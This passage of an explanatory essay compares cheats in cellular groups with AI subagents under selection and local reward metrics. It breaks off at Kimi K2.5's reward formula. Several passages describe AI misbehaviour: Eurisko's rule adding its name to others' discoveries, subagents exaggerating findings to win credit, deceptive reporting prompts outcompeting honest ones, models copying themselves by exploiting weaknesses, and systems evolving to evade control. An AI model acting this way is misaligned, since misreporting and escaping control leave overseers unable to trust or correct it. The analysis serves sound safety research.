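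Clonal growth keeps a mutant's descendants together, which makes them easier to lose by chance. If a mutant leaves 100 descendants and 1% of the population survives the sinking step, the chance of losing all the mutants is about 36% when they are scattered among 100 groups, but 98% when they are in two groups of 50. Most beneficial mutations in snowflake yeast are therefore lost by chance before selection can favour them.

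Groups that form by gathering may have another way to limit the damage from competition among their members. In *Aggregative cycles evolve as a solution to conflicts in social investment*, Miele and De Monte (2021) propose that cycles of gathering and dispersing evolved because they confine conflict to part of the life cycle.

### Bacteria whose cheats became seeds

Cheats can even become part of how a group reproduces. The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* needs oxygen, which in still broth is plentiful only at the surface. Some mutants produce a glue that holds their descendants together in a floating mat. Making the glue slows a cell's growth, so cheats that stop making it multiply faster than the other cells, and the mat eventually weakens and collapses.

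In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) used these cheats to reproduce the mats. They started each mat from one glue-making cell and left it for six days. They then moved only the cheats to fresh broth, gave them three days to produce new glue-makers by mutation, and used one of those to start the next mat. A line died out if its mat collapsed too soon or produced no cheats, or if the cheats produced no glue-makers.

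In a first experiment with 120 separate lines, every line was extinct by the sixth generation. Most died because their mats did not produce enough cheats in time. The researchers then arranged another 120 lines in 15 populations of eight and replaced each line that failed with a copy of a surviving line from the same population. They had to replace about five of the eight in every generation, but after ten generations all 15 populations still had living lines. The evolved lines left more offspring mats than their ancestors, although each mat contained fewer cells.

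In the most successful line, the change between the two forms had become much more reliable. A mutation in a DNA repair gene caused frequent copying errors in a run of seven identical DNA letters within a gene that controls the glue. Gaining or losing a letter switched the glue off, and the reverse error switched it on again. In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025) bred this line for ten more generations alongside a version in which they had repaired the mutation. Lines with the switch died out less often. Among lines without it, a mutation in another gene produced a similar switch.

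Hammerschmidt and colleagues also ran a comparison in which they discarded the cheats and started every new mat from glue-makers. Those lines improved too, but their individual cells improved just as much, so selection on cells could explain the whole gain. Cheats appeared later and in fewer of these mats, which the researchers took as a hint that suppression of cheating had begun to evolve. Only the regime that used the cheats produced groups that did better while their cells did worse, a result the researchers called fitness decoupling, although they had expected most biologists to bet on the regime without cheats. *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), which three of the four researchers co-wrote, treats the term as a metaphor with limits.

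The bacteria in these mats did not police each other, but the experimenters kept the lines in separate vials, started each mat from one cell and replaced the lines that failed. The 120 lines run without this replacement show how much depended on it.

### Digital cells that recognise their kin

Moreno and Ofria (2021), in *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, left more of the life cycle to evolution. Their cells are self-copying computer programs on a grid. Each copy either joins its parent's group or starts a new one. To reproduce, a cell uses up one unit of a resource and places its copy on a neighbouring square, which destroys any cell already there. A cell that reproduces in the middle of its own group therefore destroys a relative.

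In all four versions of the environment tested, cells in the interior of a group evolved to reproduce less than cells at its edge, and cells gave more of the resource to members of their group than to outsiders. In two strains, cells often destroyed themselves, and in one of these, self-destruction accounted for 15% of deaths. In another strain, cells used messages to adjust how they shared the resource, and this strain won all 20 contests against a version that could not send messages.

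Restraint evolved here without any rule that punished selfish cells, but Moreno and Ofria had built in two features that favour it. Cells could tell who belonged to their group. Groups also aged. As a group aged, its members lost the ability to replace dead cells and then the ability to collect the resource, so a selfish lineage that took over an old group would soon have nothing left to exploit.

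### Arms races over manipulation

The cheats described so far gain by contributing less, but a subunit can also gain by changing what others do. An ant larva, for example, might make workers more likely to raise it as a queen and less likely to raise its half-sisters as queens. Liu, West and Wild (2022) modelled this in *The evolution of manipulative cheating* by extending the version of Frank's model without policing.

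Each individual in their model divides its effort among cooperation and three other traits. Selfishness, *z*, increases its own share of what the group produces. Manipulation, *x*, diverts part of other members' reproduction to itself. Suppression, *u*, blocks others from doing the same to it. All three reduce the output of the group, which is

1 − *z̄* − *x̄* − *ū*

where the bars mark group averages. If members put half their effort into selfishness, a tenth into manipulation and a twentieth into suppression, the group produces 35% of what it could. Suppression protects the individual that invests in it, but the group pays for the defence as well as for the attack.

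Selfishness, manipulation and suppression all decline as relatedness rises. There is usually less manipulation than selfishness, since a manipulator gains only if others have reproduction to divert, and less suppression than manipulation, since suppression is useful only if there is manipulation to suppress. With one method of manipulation, the three traits settle at steady levels. When several methods can evolve and each needs its own defence, the model can produce an arms race in which the traits keep rising and falling. Policing may therefore be a recurring burden in a group of weakly related members, because suppressing one form of cheating leaves room for the next. Close relatives mostly avoid this burden because they have little to gain from manipulation.

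### How few altered cells can redirect a collective

Experiments on neural cellular automata test how much harm a variant can do once inside a group. A neural cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all run the same small neural network. Each cell responds only to its own state and those of its neighbours, and training adjusts the network until these local responses produce a chosen overall pattern. In one system, cells arranged in the shape of a handwritten digit exchange signals until they agree on which digit they form. In another, a single cell grows into a picture of a lizard that repairs itself after damage.

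Randazzo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata*, froze the original cells' networks and trained a new kind of cell to mislead them. In the digit system, the new cells had to make the whole group report an eight, whatever digit it formed. The new cells made up 10% of the group during training, but afterwards 1% was often enough. Training them took as few as 2,000 steps, roughly a hundredth of what the original system needed. When the researchers removed the new cells, most digits returned to the right answer, so the new cells had to keep signalling to maintain the error.

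The lizard was much harder to subvert. When a tenth of its cells were intruders, they sometimes removed its tail but failed completely to turn it red. Turning it red took 60% intruders, and even then the picture became unstable if it ran for longer than it had in training. Randazzo and colleagues suggest that the digit cells are vulnerable because they must always be ready to change their answer. A new line drawn far away can make a stroke of a one into part of a seven, so each cell has to rely on signals that it cannot check, whereas the lizard's cells only ever have to build one picture.

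These intruders stayed where the researchers put them, but in *Adversarial Takeover of Neural Cellular Automata*, Cavuoti, Sacco and colleagues let intruders multiply. An intruder could not kill an original cell directly, but it could send signals that led the cell to shut itself down. Starting from a two-by-two patch, the intruders replaced the whole lizard and turned it red. They could do this even when training kept their networks close to those of the original cells.

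At first, however, the intruders did not spread. They began to take over only after Cavuoti and colleagues added a training penalty for every original cell that survived. In both studies the researchers trained the intruders for their task, so the results show what a harmful variant can achieve but not how often one would arise.

### When a group holds together without policing

Self-organisation did not protect any of these groups from cheats. The groups that kept cooperating, or improved as groups, restarted from a single cell and competed with other groups that could replace them. The snowflake cluster restarts this way because of its shape, whereas the experimenters restarted the bacterial mats. A group that lacks both conditions can still persist, as Vroomans and Colizzi's clusters did, if cheating is limited or members do not benefit from leaving, but its members may do less and less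 for one another.

Another safeguard is to make cheating harm the cheat. In some microbes, the genes behind a cooperative trait also affect something the cell needs for its own growth, so a mutant that stops cooperating harms itself. This double effect, called pleiotropy, aligns the cell's interests with the group's by construction. The model in *Pleiotropic constraints promote the evolution of cooperation in cellular groups* predicts that this link will often evolve even when it has disadvantages, and even in groups that already have a germline.

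The case for policing is strongest when groups mix unrelated members, or grow large and keep their variants for a long time, because selection among groups is then too weak to remove cheats. In neural cellular automata, a variant can also do harm however slowly it multiplies. When the members of a group act on signals they cannot check, altering one member in a hundred can be enough to mislead the rest, even if the others are identical and share the same goal.

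## Whether AI subagents undergo anything like selfish selection

Cheats spread in yeast flocs and bacterial mats because the cells mutate, pass on their mutations and leave unequal numbers of descendants. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, restates these conditions, which come from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, in terms that also fit software. Individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must propagate faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet all three conditions, but he is writing about agents that compete for adoption by companies and armies, and the subagents inside one system are a different population.

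Whether selection makes subagents selfish also depends on whether it acts on the whole system or on each subagent. Suppose the developers of the code-review system judge it by its finished reviews and keep or replace all four subagents together. The within-group term in the formula for the two levels of selection is then zero, so a subagent that spoils the reviews is replaced along with the other three. If the developers judge each subagent separately, they can keep one that scores well even as the reviews get worse.

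Selection does not require anything like reproduction. Hendrycks points out that a new model inherits from older ones even when developers train it from scratch, because they reuse the architecture, data and training environment. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that natural selection can drive evolution even among units that never reproduce. So the useful questions about a composite system are what persists after a task, whether the things that persist differ from one another, and whether each persists because of its own score or the system's result.

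### Why shared weights are only partly like shared genes

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the nearest thing it has to a genome. Copies of one model have identical weights, so a composite system built from a single model is like a clone in one respect. If every run loads the same file, no copy's weights can become more common than another's, and stopping one copy loses nothing that the others lack. Similarly, when a body cell dies to benefit its sister cells, its death loses no genes that they lack.

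Unlike cells in a clone, copies of a language model do not necessarily share goals. Cells in a clone work together because selection has favoured, over many generations, genes that make cells help carriers of the same genes. No comparable process has shaped language models to favour their own copies, and a copy's goals depend largely on its prompt. Developers even set identical networks against each other on purpose. In self-play, a network plays against itself and each side tries to win. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* discusses self-play as a source of steadily harder opponents. Two cells with a relatedness of 1 have little to fight over, but identical weights mean only that copies would behave alike if they had the same instructions.

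Subagents can also inherit differences outside their shared weights, in prompts, memories, stored skills and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that fit a model to one job. Two copies of a model with different stored prompts are unrelated at the prompt, just as a cancer cell is unrelated to its neighbours at the mutated gene. If the system keeps the prompt that scores higher, sharing weights does not prevent a selfish prompt from spreading.

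Training can create conflict within the shared weights. If developers reward the security and style roles separately but use both rewards to update one set of weights, the rewards may pull the weights in different directions, much as the two parties in Rautiala and Gardner's model pull one organism towards different optima. This isn't selection among subagents, because no copy displaces another, but one role could still improve while the other gets worse.

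### What outlasts a task

The simplest composite systems have variation but no inheritance. A developer writes a prompt for each role, the subagents run, and nothing they did affects the next run. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler on such systems, which may start dozens of models for brief tasks with "no persistent, unified entity" behind them. Frozen subagents such as Kimi's also have no inheritance, unless the system keeps something else about them from one run to the next.

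Separately trained specialists do persist, because the developers store their weights. Competition is then usually between versions of the same specialist. A new security reviewer competes with the old one for the same job, as two variants of a gene compete for the same place on a chromosome, but neither competes with the style reviewer. The new version may replace the old one because it scores better when tested alone, which is selection on the individual specialist, or because the whole team does better with it.

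Specialist models can also be combined to produce new ones. Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) describes a method that merges pieces of existing models and keeps the most successful merges. When Sakana merged image generators using only Japanese prompts, the resulting model improved in Japanese and remained strong in English. The models compete for a limited amount of credit on each training example, so a model gains most on examples where few others succeed. This favours specialists that complement one another.

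Some subagents create subagents of their own, so a large task could contain several generations. Each child inherits the instructions its parent writes, and these can change at each step. The lineage normally ends with the task, as the lineages of body cells end with the body. The exception is anything a subagent writes to permanent storage, which outlasts the task as the germline outlasts the body. But even a lineage that left nothing behind could, in a system that runs for weeks, keep creating subagents until it used up a shared computing budget before the task was finished, as a tumour uses up the body's resources.

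Stores of prompts and skills come closest to a population of selfish genes. Imagine a store with two versions of a security reviewer's prompt, each used half the time. With the careful version, the subagent reports four flaws per review and 80% of its reviews are useful. With the greedy version, it reports twelve and 60% are useful. If the system then uses each version in proportion to its previous use multiplied by the number of flaws it reported, the greedy version's share rises to 75%, 90% and 96% over three rounds. If the system changes only the level of selection, weighting the same prompts by the share of their reviews that are useful, the greedy version's share falls to 43%, 36% and 30%.

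Fair meiosis solves the equivalent problem for genes by tying their spread to the success of the bodies that carry them. A store that keeps skills according to the results of whole tasks has a similar effect, but those results are a noisy measure of what each subagent contributed. If *k* subagents contribute equally and independently to a result, the correlation between one subagent's contribution and the result is 1/√*k*, or 0.25 for a team of 16. Selection on whole results therefore removes a useless skill slowly, which gives developers a reason to score individual contributions.

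Faster search does not help if the score is wrong. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare populations that adapt by natural selection alone, by inheriting what individuals learn, and by letting agents generate variants of themselves and keep the best. In their model, individuals choose between two actions, and only one succeeds in each generation. A population grows fastest if the share of its members choosing an action, *f*, equals the probability that the action succeeds, *p*. The growth it loses otherwise is

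*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

When learning is effective enough, agents that search for their own improvements adapt fastest. But if they score variants against the wrong target, testing more variants only gets them to that target sooner. With a true *p* of 0.7 and an evaluator that rewards 0.9, the formula gives a permanent loss of about 0.15, so the population typically grows 14% less in each generation than it could. Lo and Zhao find that selection on real outcomes can eventually, perhaps slowly, correct the error. For a store of skills, the result of the whole task is the equivalent of a real outcome.

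Agents from different owners meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Each owner has its own model, prompts and goals, and keeps or copies whatever earns money. Hendrycks expects owners to constrain their agents to different degrees, with some telling an agent not to break the law and others telling it not to get caught. An agent with weaker constraints has more options and will sometimes outcompete a stricter one. A team hired from such a market resembles the open groups that Boomsma excludes from major transitions, since its members come from outside, leave again, and can gain overall even if they lose the customer who hired the team.

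| Arrangement | What lasts or multiplies | What selects it | Does selection act on the part or the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model with hand-written prompts | The weights, which are identical | Nothing during use | Neither |
| Separately trained specialists | Each specialist's weights | Tests of the specialist, or of the team that includes it | Part or whole, depending on the test |
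| Subagents that create subagents | Instructions passed from parent to child | The parent's choices and the computing budget | Part, until the task ends |
| Prompts or skills kept by score | Text or code | The item's own score, or the results of tasks that used it | Part or whole, depending on the score |
| Agents from different owners | Agents and their settings | Customers and revenue | Mostly the part |

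Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers check a system for a working evolutionary loop. They list five properties: the system can create new instances by itself, its prompts, memories or tools persist, it can vary them, something such as a reward or a market selects among them, and it can act on its surroundings. Their example is Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, subagents, skills and memory during one continuous run. The list would identify many systems that deserve attention, but it does not distinguish selection on the parts from selection on the whole. A system could have all five properties while selecting only for better overall results.

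### Rules that had to cooperate and compete

Computer scientists met this problem long before language models. In the 1970s John Holland, who also developed genetic algorithms, introduced classifier systems, in which a population of if-then rules learns to act together. A rule whose condition fits the current situation bids part of its strength for the right to act. The winner gives its bid to the rule that acted before it and set up the situation, and the rule that acts when a reward arrives receives that reward. Strength therefore passes back along a chain of rules. Holland called this scheme the bucket brigade and described its properties in the opening paper of the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (1985). Periodically, a genetic algorithm copies and varies the strong rules and deletes weak ones.

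The rules in a classifier system are subunits in the full sense, since they vary, inherit and multiply individually. In a 1989 critical review of these systems, Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg described the resulting tension between rules in a chain, which depend on one another yet compete for places in the same population. Suppose one rule opens a door and another collects the prize behind it. If copies of the collecting rule crowd out the opening rule, the door stays shut and both become worthless. The collecting rule has multiplied at the expense of a partner it needs, without exploiting a flaw in the reward.

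In a related failure, a rule that applies to many situations receives high rewards in some of them. It can then become strong enough to win in others, where it gives the wrong answer and displaces correct rules that receive smaller rewards. Such greedy rules could lower the performance of the whole system. In 1995 Wilson changed the algorithm so that a rule's chance of reproducing depends on how accurately it predicts its reward. In his version, XCS, each rule competes to reproduce against others that apply to the same situation. A rule therefore gets no reproductive advantage from applying to situations where its reward is high only some of the time.

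As a different remedy, Wilson and Goldberg had suggested joining rules into "corporations" that the genetic algorithm would treat as single units. This is close to what biologists call a major transition, because the members could then multiply only together. Other researchers, beginning with Stephen Smith at the University of Pittsburgh, had already gone further and made complete sets of rules compete. That removes selection within the set, but it is hard to tell from the overall score which rule deserves the credit. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, evaluated both whole sets and individual rules in one system and found that this could improve learning.

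Eurisko, an AI program that Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s and early 1980s, produced a parasitic rule. The program invented rules of thumb and gave each one a value based on the discoveries the rule had helped to make. One new rule quickly reached almost the highest value possible. Lenat found that whenever other rules made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

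### The Hayek economy

In the 1990s the computer scientist Eric Baum designed an economy of small programs, named Hayek after the economist Friedrich Hayek, to make such behaviour unprofitable. At each step the agents bid for ownership of the task. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, changes the state of the task, and sells it to the next winning bidder. Whoever owns the task when a reward arrives keeps the money. Agents that run out of money disappear, and rich ones produce varied offspring.

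Baum put two constraints on the economy. First, money is conserved, so apart from external rewards and charges, one agent can gain only what another pays. Second, everything has an owner, so an agent must buy the right to a reward before it can take a share. Suppose an agent buys a half-finished puzzle for 7 units and moves it closer to a solution worth 10. Another agent may then pay 9 for it. If the first agent had done nothing, it would have no reason to expect more than 7 back. If agents could create money, two of them could grow rich by selling the same unsolved puzzle back and forth. Baum blamed violations of these constraints for much of the trouble in classifier systems, where several rules could share a reward that only some had helped to earn.

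In 2000 Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported that a version of the economy that started from random code had learned to solve almost all of a set of block-stacking problems with target stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods could handle stacks of at most eight. It also learned to unscramble about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube. Twenty years later, Michael Chang and colleagues designed auctions for learning agents in which the best solution for the whole system is also an equilibrium among agents that each pursue their own profit.

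Selection in Hayek acts on individual agents, yet it still produced cooperation, which counts against the idea that scoring parts separately must end in parasitism. The design has no verifier or sanctions and aligns the agents by construction, because the program allows no transaction except a sale. It also depends on buyers being able to inspect what they are buying, as Hayek's agents can inspect the stack of blocks before they bid. A language-model subagent that buys a report from another may have no easy way to tell whether the report is sound, and property rights alone will not protect it from a seller that has learned to write convincing but unsound ones.

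### Experts that starve their neighbours

In mixture-of-experts models, one part can crowd out others even though nothing in the system is an agent, but this is only analogous to selfish selection. Some layers of such a model contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. An expert learns mainly from the text it receives. If one starts out slightly better, the router sends it more text, so it learns faster and receives still more, while the other experts hardly learn at all.

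Noam Shazeer and colleagues described this loop in 2017. Without correction, the busiest expert in one comparison handled nearly 18 times the average load. The researchers then added a training penalty that grows with the square of the relative spread in the experts' shares of the work. The busiest expert's load fell to between 1.1 and 1.5 times the average, and perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, fell from 39.8 to about 35.6. Because a strong penalty interferes with learning, DeepSeek-V3's developers later relied mainly on a gentler method, raising the router's score for underused experts and lowering it for overused ones.

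No expert copies itself, and the favoured one gains by being better at the start rather than by harming the others. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) similarly argues that neural network training can look like selection among a network's random starting weights, but that the cycle does not repeat because nothing adds new variation to what training has built. Load balancing nevertheless resembles the equal division of resources in Frank's model of policing. An orchestrator that chose subagents by their past success, and let only the chosen ones gain experience, could create the same loop.

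The forum post *Selection processes for subagents* raises the further possibility that training favours networks containing several agent-like modules, for instance because the networks' tasks change one part at a time. That would explain why a network comes to have subagents, but it would not mean that those subagents multiply at one another's expense.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

*Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, a founder of the theory of major transitions, warns that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. In an ecosystem, it argues, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception,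 even in very simple systems. One of its examples is Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s in which programs competed for memory and processor time. The original program had 80 instructions, but parasites with only 45 soon evolved, which reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that current AI is domesticated. He published a shorter version of the argument, *Domesticated, not feral*, in the same journal in July. The dispute is partly about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves and an archive keeps the variants. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that an agent's success in producing offspring depends largely on two sets of programming problems that people chose, so people still decide what survives. He also argues that having many users does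 not make a market like wild nature. Thousands of breeders with different tastes produced the many kinds of dog, and the diversity of breeders made it less likely that all dogs would evolve in one direction.

Boudry is right about the Darwin Gödel Machine, and his account fits nearly every composite system described so far. In a skill store, for example, a person chose the score that determines which skills are kept. But his argument is about whether AI systems will evolve against humans. A breeder's control is much less reassuring when the question is whether parts will evolve against one another, because the result depends on whether the breeder measures individuals or the group. Selecting domesticated hens one by one for the eggs they lay can favour birds that do well by attacking their cage-mates. In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir instead selected whole families by how they performed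 together in shared cages. Within a few generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to about 9%, and yearly production rose from 91 eggs per hen to 237.

Müller and colleagues have a separate objection to the comparison with livestock. An announcement from Szathmáry's institute, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research), says that breeding made animals easier to control, whereas selection for intelligence will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping. It adds that imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are a weak comparison for subagents, because a chess program can raise its score only by playing better chess, while a subagent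 that reports on its own work can also raise its score by how it describes that work.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and in which models copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they reached. They grant that evolution did not produce these abilities. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged by behaviour and appearance alone. He holds that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds.

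That last claim is true of many deployed models but need not be true of their parts. Boudry says deception can evolve only if deceptive variants outcompete honest ones over many generations, and he expects AI companies to select against any deception they find. If a system stores reporting prompts and keeps those whose reports the orchestrator accepted, deceptive prompts could outcompete honest ones over generations that last minutes. Company retraining would remove only the prompts that someone had caught. None of the studies cited in the exchange shows this happening among subagents, so it remains a prediction based on how such systems are built.

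The sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Boudry and Simon Friederich first made the case for domestication in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), where they concede that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could pose a grave danger. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

### Parts that a system makes for itself

Transitions in individuality are usually divided into fraternal ones, in which relatives stay together, and egalitarian ones, in which unrelated individuals join. An orchestrator that writes its own subagents does not quite fit either category. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) proposes a further category for new individuals whose components arise inside a single lineage and then become part of how it reproduces. Components that arise inside a lineage can have different outcomes. A duplicated gene usually remains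 an ordinary part of the organism, while a transmissible cancer like the Tasmanian devils' becomes a separate lineage that evolves on its own. In bacterial mats studied by Hammerschmidt, Rainey and colleagues, the exploiting cells became the seeds of new groups.

On Rainey's account, which of these outcomes occurs depends on whether reproduction and inheritance come to operate on the composite. He considers AI mainly as a partner of human beings, but one of his cases applies directly to composite systems. Businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a company's routines, knowledge and decision procedures were all held in portable AI systems, its owners could copy them together into a new setting and recruit new staff around them. The market would then select among whole combinations of business and AI. Copying everything together has the effect of a single-cell bottleneck,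 since no component can be passed on without the rest. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, an earlier paper by Rainey, stresses that outside circumstances can impose this kind of selection even if the parts have not already evolved to cooperate. Developers can also impose it by copying and retiring a team of subagents as a unit.

Rainey warns that the parts usually lose their autonomy in such a transition, whichever of them came first. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, by Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, explains that a larger unit can take this autonomy away by shaping the information that reaches smaller ones, and that simple units are easier to control this way than clever ones. Parts tend to become simpler during transitions. Mitochondria, for example, have lost most of their genes, and workers in some insect societies have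 smaller brains. Parts that can still innovate independently, as cancer cells and egg-laying workers do, can threaten the whole and make policing worthwhile despite the resources it takes. An orchestrator also controls what its subagents see, but developers generally build subagents from the most capable general-purpose models they can afford, so these parts have not been simplified.

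## What happens when subagents optimise local metrics

Training, like selection, can make subagents work against the system they belong to, even if nobody copies or discards any subagents.

The following example is invented and serves only as an illustration. Three subagents research parts of one report, and the orchestrator has room for only some of what they find. The developers score each subagent by how much of the report's value comes from its material. A subagent can spend its effort on research or on grabbing space, for instance by making its findings sound more important than they are. Let *z*ᵢ be the share of its effort that subagent *i* spends on grabbing, and *z̄* the average for all three. The team's output is 1 − *z̄*, and each subagent earns

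(*z*ᵢ/*z̄*)(1 − *z̄*)

If all three spend 0.3 of their effort on grabbing, the output is 0.7 and each earns 0.7. If one raises its share to 0.4, it earns 0.8, the other two earn 0.6 and the output falls to 0.67. Training that reinforces higher scores therefore pushes all three towards more grabbing. When they all spend the same share *z*, a subagent that slightly increases its own share raises its earnings at a rate of 2/(3*z*) − 1. This rate stays positive until *z* reaches 2/3, where the output is 1/3 and each subagent earns a third of what it would have earned if nobody had grabbed.

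The formula is the same as Frank's for a group without policing, with relatedness set to its value for a group of three strangers. But nothing in this example reproduces, and the subagents may be copies of one model with identical weights. The loss appears whenever training adjusts each role to improve its own score while treating the other roles' behaviour as fixed.

Suppose the developers now replace a fraction *s* of each subagent's score with the team's output. More grabbing then stops paying at

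*z*\* = 2(1 − *s*)/(3 − 2*s*)

| Fraction of the reward that comes from the team's output | Effort spent on grabbing | Team's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 9/10 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| All | 0 | 1 |

Even when only a tenth of the reward is local, the team loses a sixth of its output. The largest class of training methods in Zhang's collection uses mixed rewards like this. But the illustration is extreme, because grabbing produces nothing, while most real local metrics also reward some useful work.

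### When a local metric is safe

The three scores in the illustration always add up to three times the team's output, but subagents pursuing such scores need not improve that output. Wolpert and Tumer (2011) explain in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* that one part of a sum can rise while the total falls. Their stricter requirement is that a change by one agent raises its own score if and only if it raises the score of the whole, and they call a system that meets this requirement factored. In the code-review system, the security subagent's flaw count fails this test because false alarms raise the count without improving the review.

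Their example of the problem is a road network. Six drivers travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, which costs each driver ten times the number of drivers on it, and a wide stretch, which costs 50 plus the number of drivers on it. With three drivers on each route, everyone pays 30 + 53 = 83. Then a new road connects the two narrow stretches, at a cost of 10 plus the number of drivers on it. The first driver to consider this shortcut faces the following figures:

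| | Old route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's own cost | 83 | 81 |
| Total cost for all six drivers | 498 | 524 |
| Total cost without this driver | 393 | 393 |
| Cost the driver adds | 105 | 131 |

The driver saves 2 by taking the shortcut, but the group as a whole loses 26. Others follow until two drivers use each of the three routes and every journey comes to 92. The extra road has made every journey worse, an effect known as Braess's paradox.

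The last row of the table points to a score that avoids the problem, the difference reward:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(all) − *G*(all without *i*)

*G* is the score of the whole system, here the negative of the total cost. Taking the shortcut lowers the driver's difference reward from −105 to −131, a fall of 26, and *G* falls by the same amount. The driver's choices always change both by the same amount, because they don't affect the term that leaves the driver out. In the three-subagent illustration, a difference reward would likewise remove any reason to grab.

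Giving every agent the whole team's score is equally safe, but agents learn slowly from it because, in a large team, the effect of any one agent's actions is hard to detect among the effects of everyone else's. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* defines a score's learnability as the ratio of how much it changes when the agent behaves differently to how much it changes when the others do. The difference reward is easier to learn from because it subtracts much of what the others contribute. If contributions simply add up, it equals the agent's own contribution. The flaw count rewards the wrong behaviour, although it is easier still to learn from, since it depends only on what the security subagent does.

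Wolpert and Tumer tested these ideas on simulated data networks in which an agent at each router chose where to send traffic. When every router minimised the cost of its own traffic, average costs were up to 32% higher than when routers learned from approximate difference rewards. The learning routers did better even though they had only rough estimates of the costs and the other routers had exact figures.

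Those rewards were approximate because an agent's choice also affects what other agents do later, and an exact calculation would have to remove all of those effects. Language-model teams face the same difficulty, since a subagent's report can change everything the orchestrator does next.

Duplicated work creates another problem. If two subagents report the same serious flaw, neither earns any difference reward for it, because the other's report would have put it in the review anyway. Either can stop looking for the flaw without losing reward, but if both stop at once, the review misses it. A safe metric ensures that no subagent gains by a change that harms the whole, but the team may still miss the best arrangement, particularly where several subagents would have to change together.

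### Learning a safe metric from the whole system's results

For most composite AI systems, no formula gives the value of one component's output. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to estimate that value and uses the estimate as the component's local reward. This local reward is supposed to agree with the overall result. If one output gets a higher local reward than another, it should lead, on average, to an overall result at least as good after the later components have run.

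To train the local reward, the method runs the system up to one component and samples two different outputs from that component. It then completes the task several times from each output and records which output gives the better average result. After training on many of these comparisons, the local reward can rank new outputs without running the rest of the system.

A local reward can become inaccurate when other components change. For example, if developers improve the component that writes search queries, the one that reads the results receives inputs that its reward was never trained on. Optimas therefore keeps updating the local rewards with small batches of new comparisons. It also accepts a change to a component only if the whole system does better on a set of test cases. This selects for the performance of the whole system, so Optimas rejects a change that improves only a component's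 local reward.

The researchers tested the method on five systems and compared it with several others, including DSPy, a widely used tool for optimising prompts:

| Task | Before optimisation | DSPy | Optimas | Pairs of outputs the local rewards rank correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 18.2 | 24.2 | 85% |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 60.3 | 69.1 | 65% |
| Biomedical search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 | 77% |
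| Questions that need several documents | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 72% |
| Code generation | 36.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 | 91% |

Optimas was the only method to improve all five systems, and on average it beat the best alternative by 11.92%. DSPy's two declines are about as large as the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that optimising prompts harms a system.

The last column matters more for designing local metrics. The learned rewards ranked about 78% of pairs correctly on average. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ranked 49.5% correctly when the researchers gave it 20 examples and asked it to score the outputs, which is no better than chance. Newer models may judge better, but a developer who asks a language model to grade each subagent's work cannot assume that the grades correlate with the final result.

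Even the learned rewards were wrong about one pair in five, so the final test on the whole system is necessary. They also reproduce any fault in the overall score. On the questions that need several documents, that score penalises unnecessary words, and the local reward for the component that writes the answer came to favour short outputs. If users had wanted explanations, a local reward that agreed perfectly with the score would still have trained the component to leave them out.

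### An orchestrator that created needless subagents

A metric can mislead the orchestrator as well, although it has no rivals inside the system. The training of *Kimi K2.5* is the best-documented case. Its developers wanted the orchestrator to learn when to divide a task among subagents working in parallel. At first it tended to do everything through a single agent, a failure they call serial collapse. They therefore used a reward with three parts:

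*r* = *λ*₁*r*(parallel) + *λ*₂*r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

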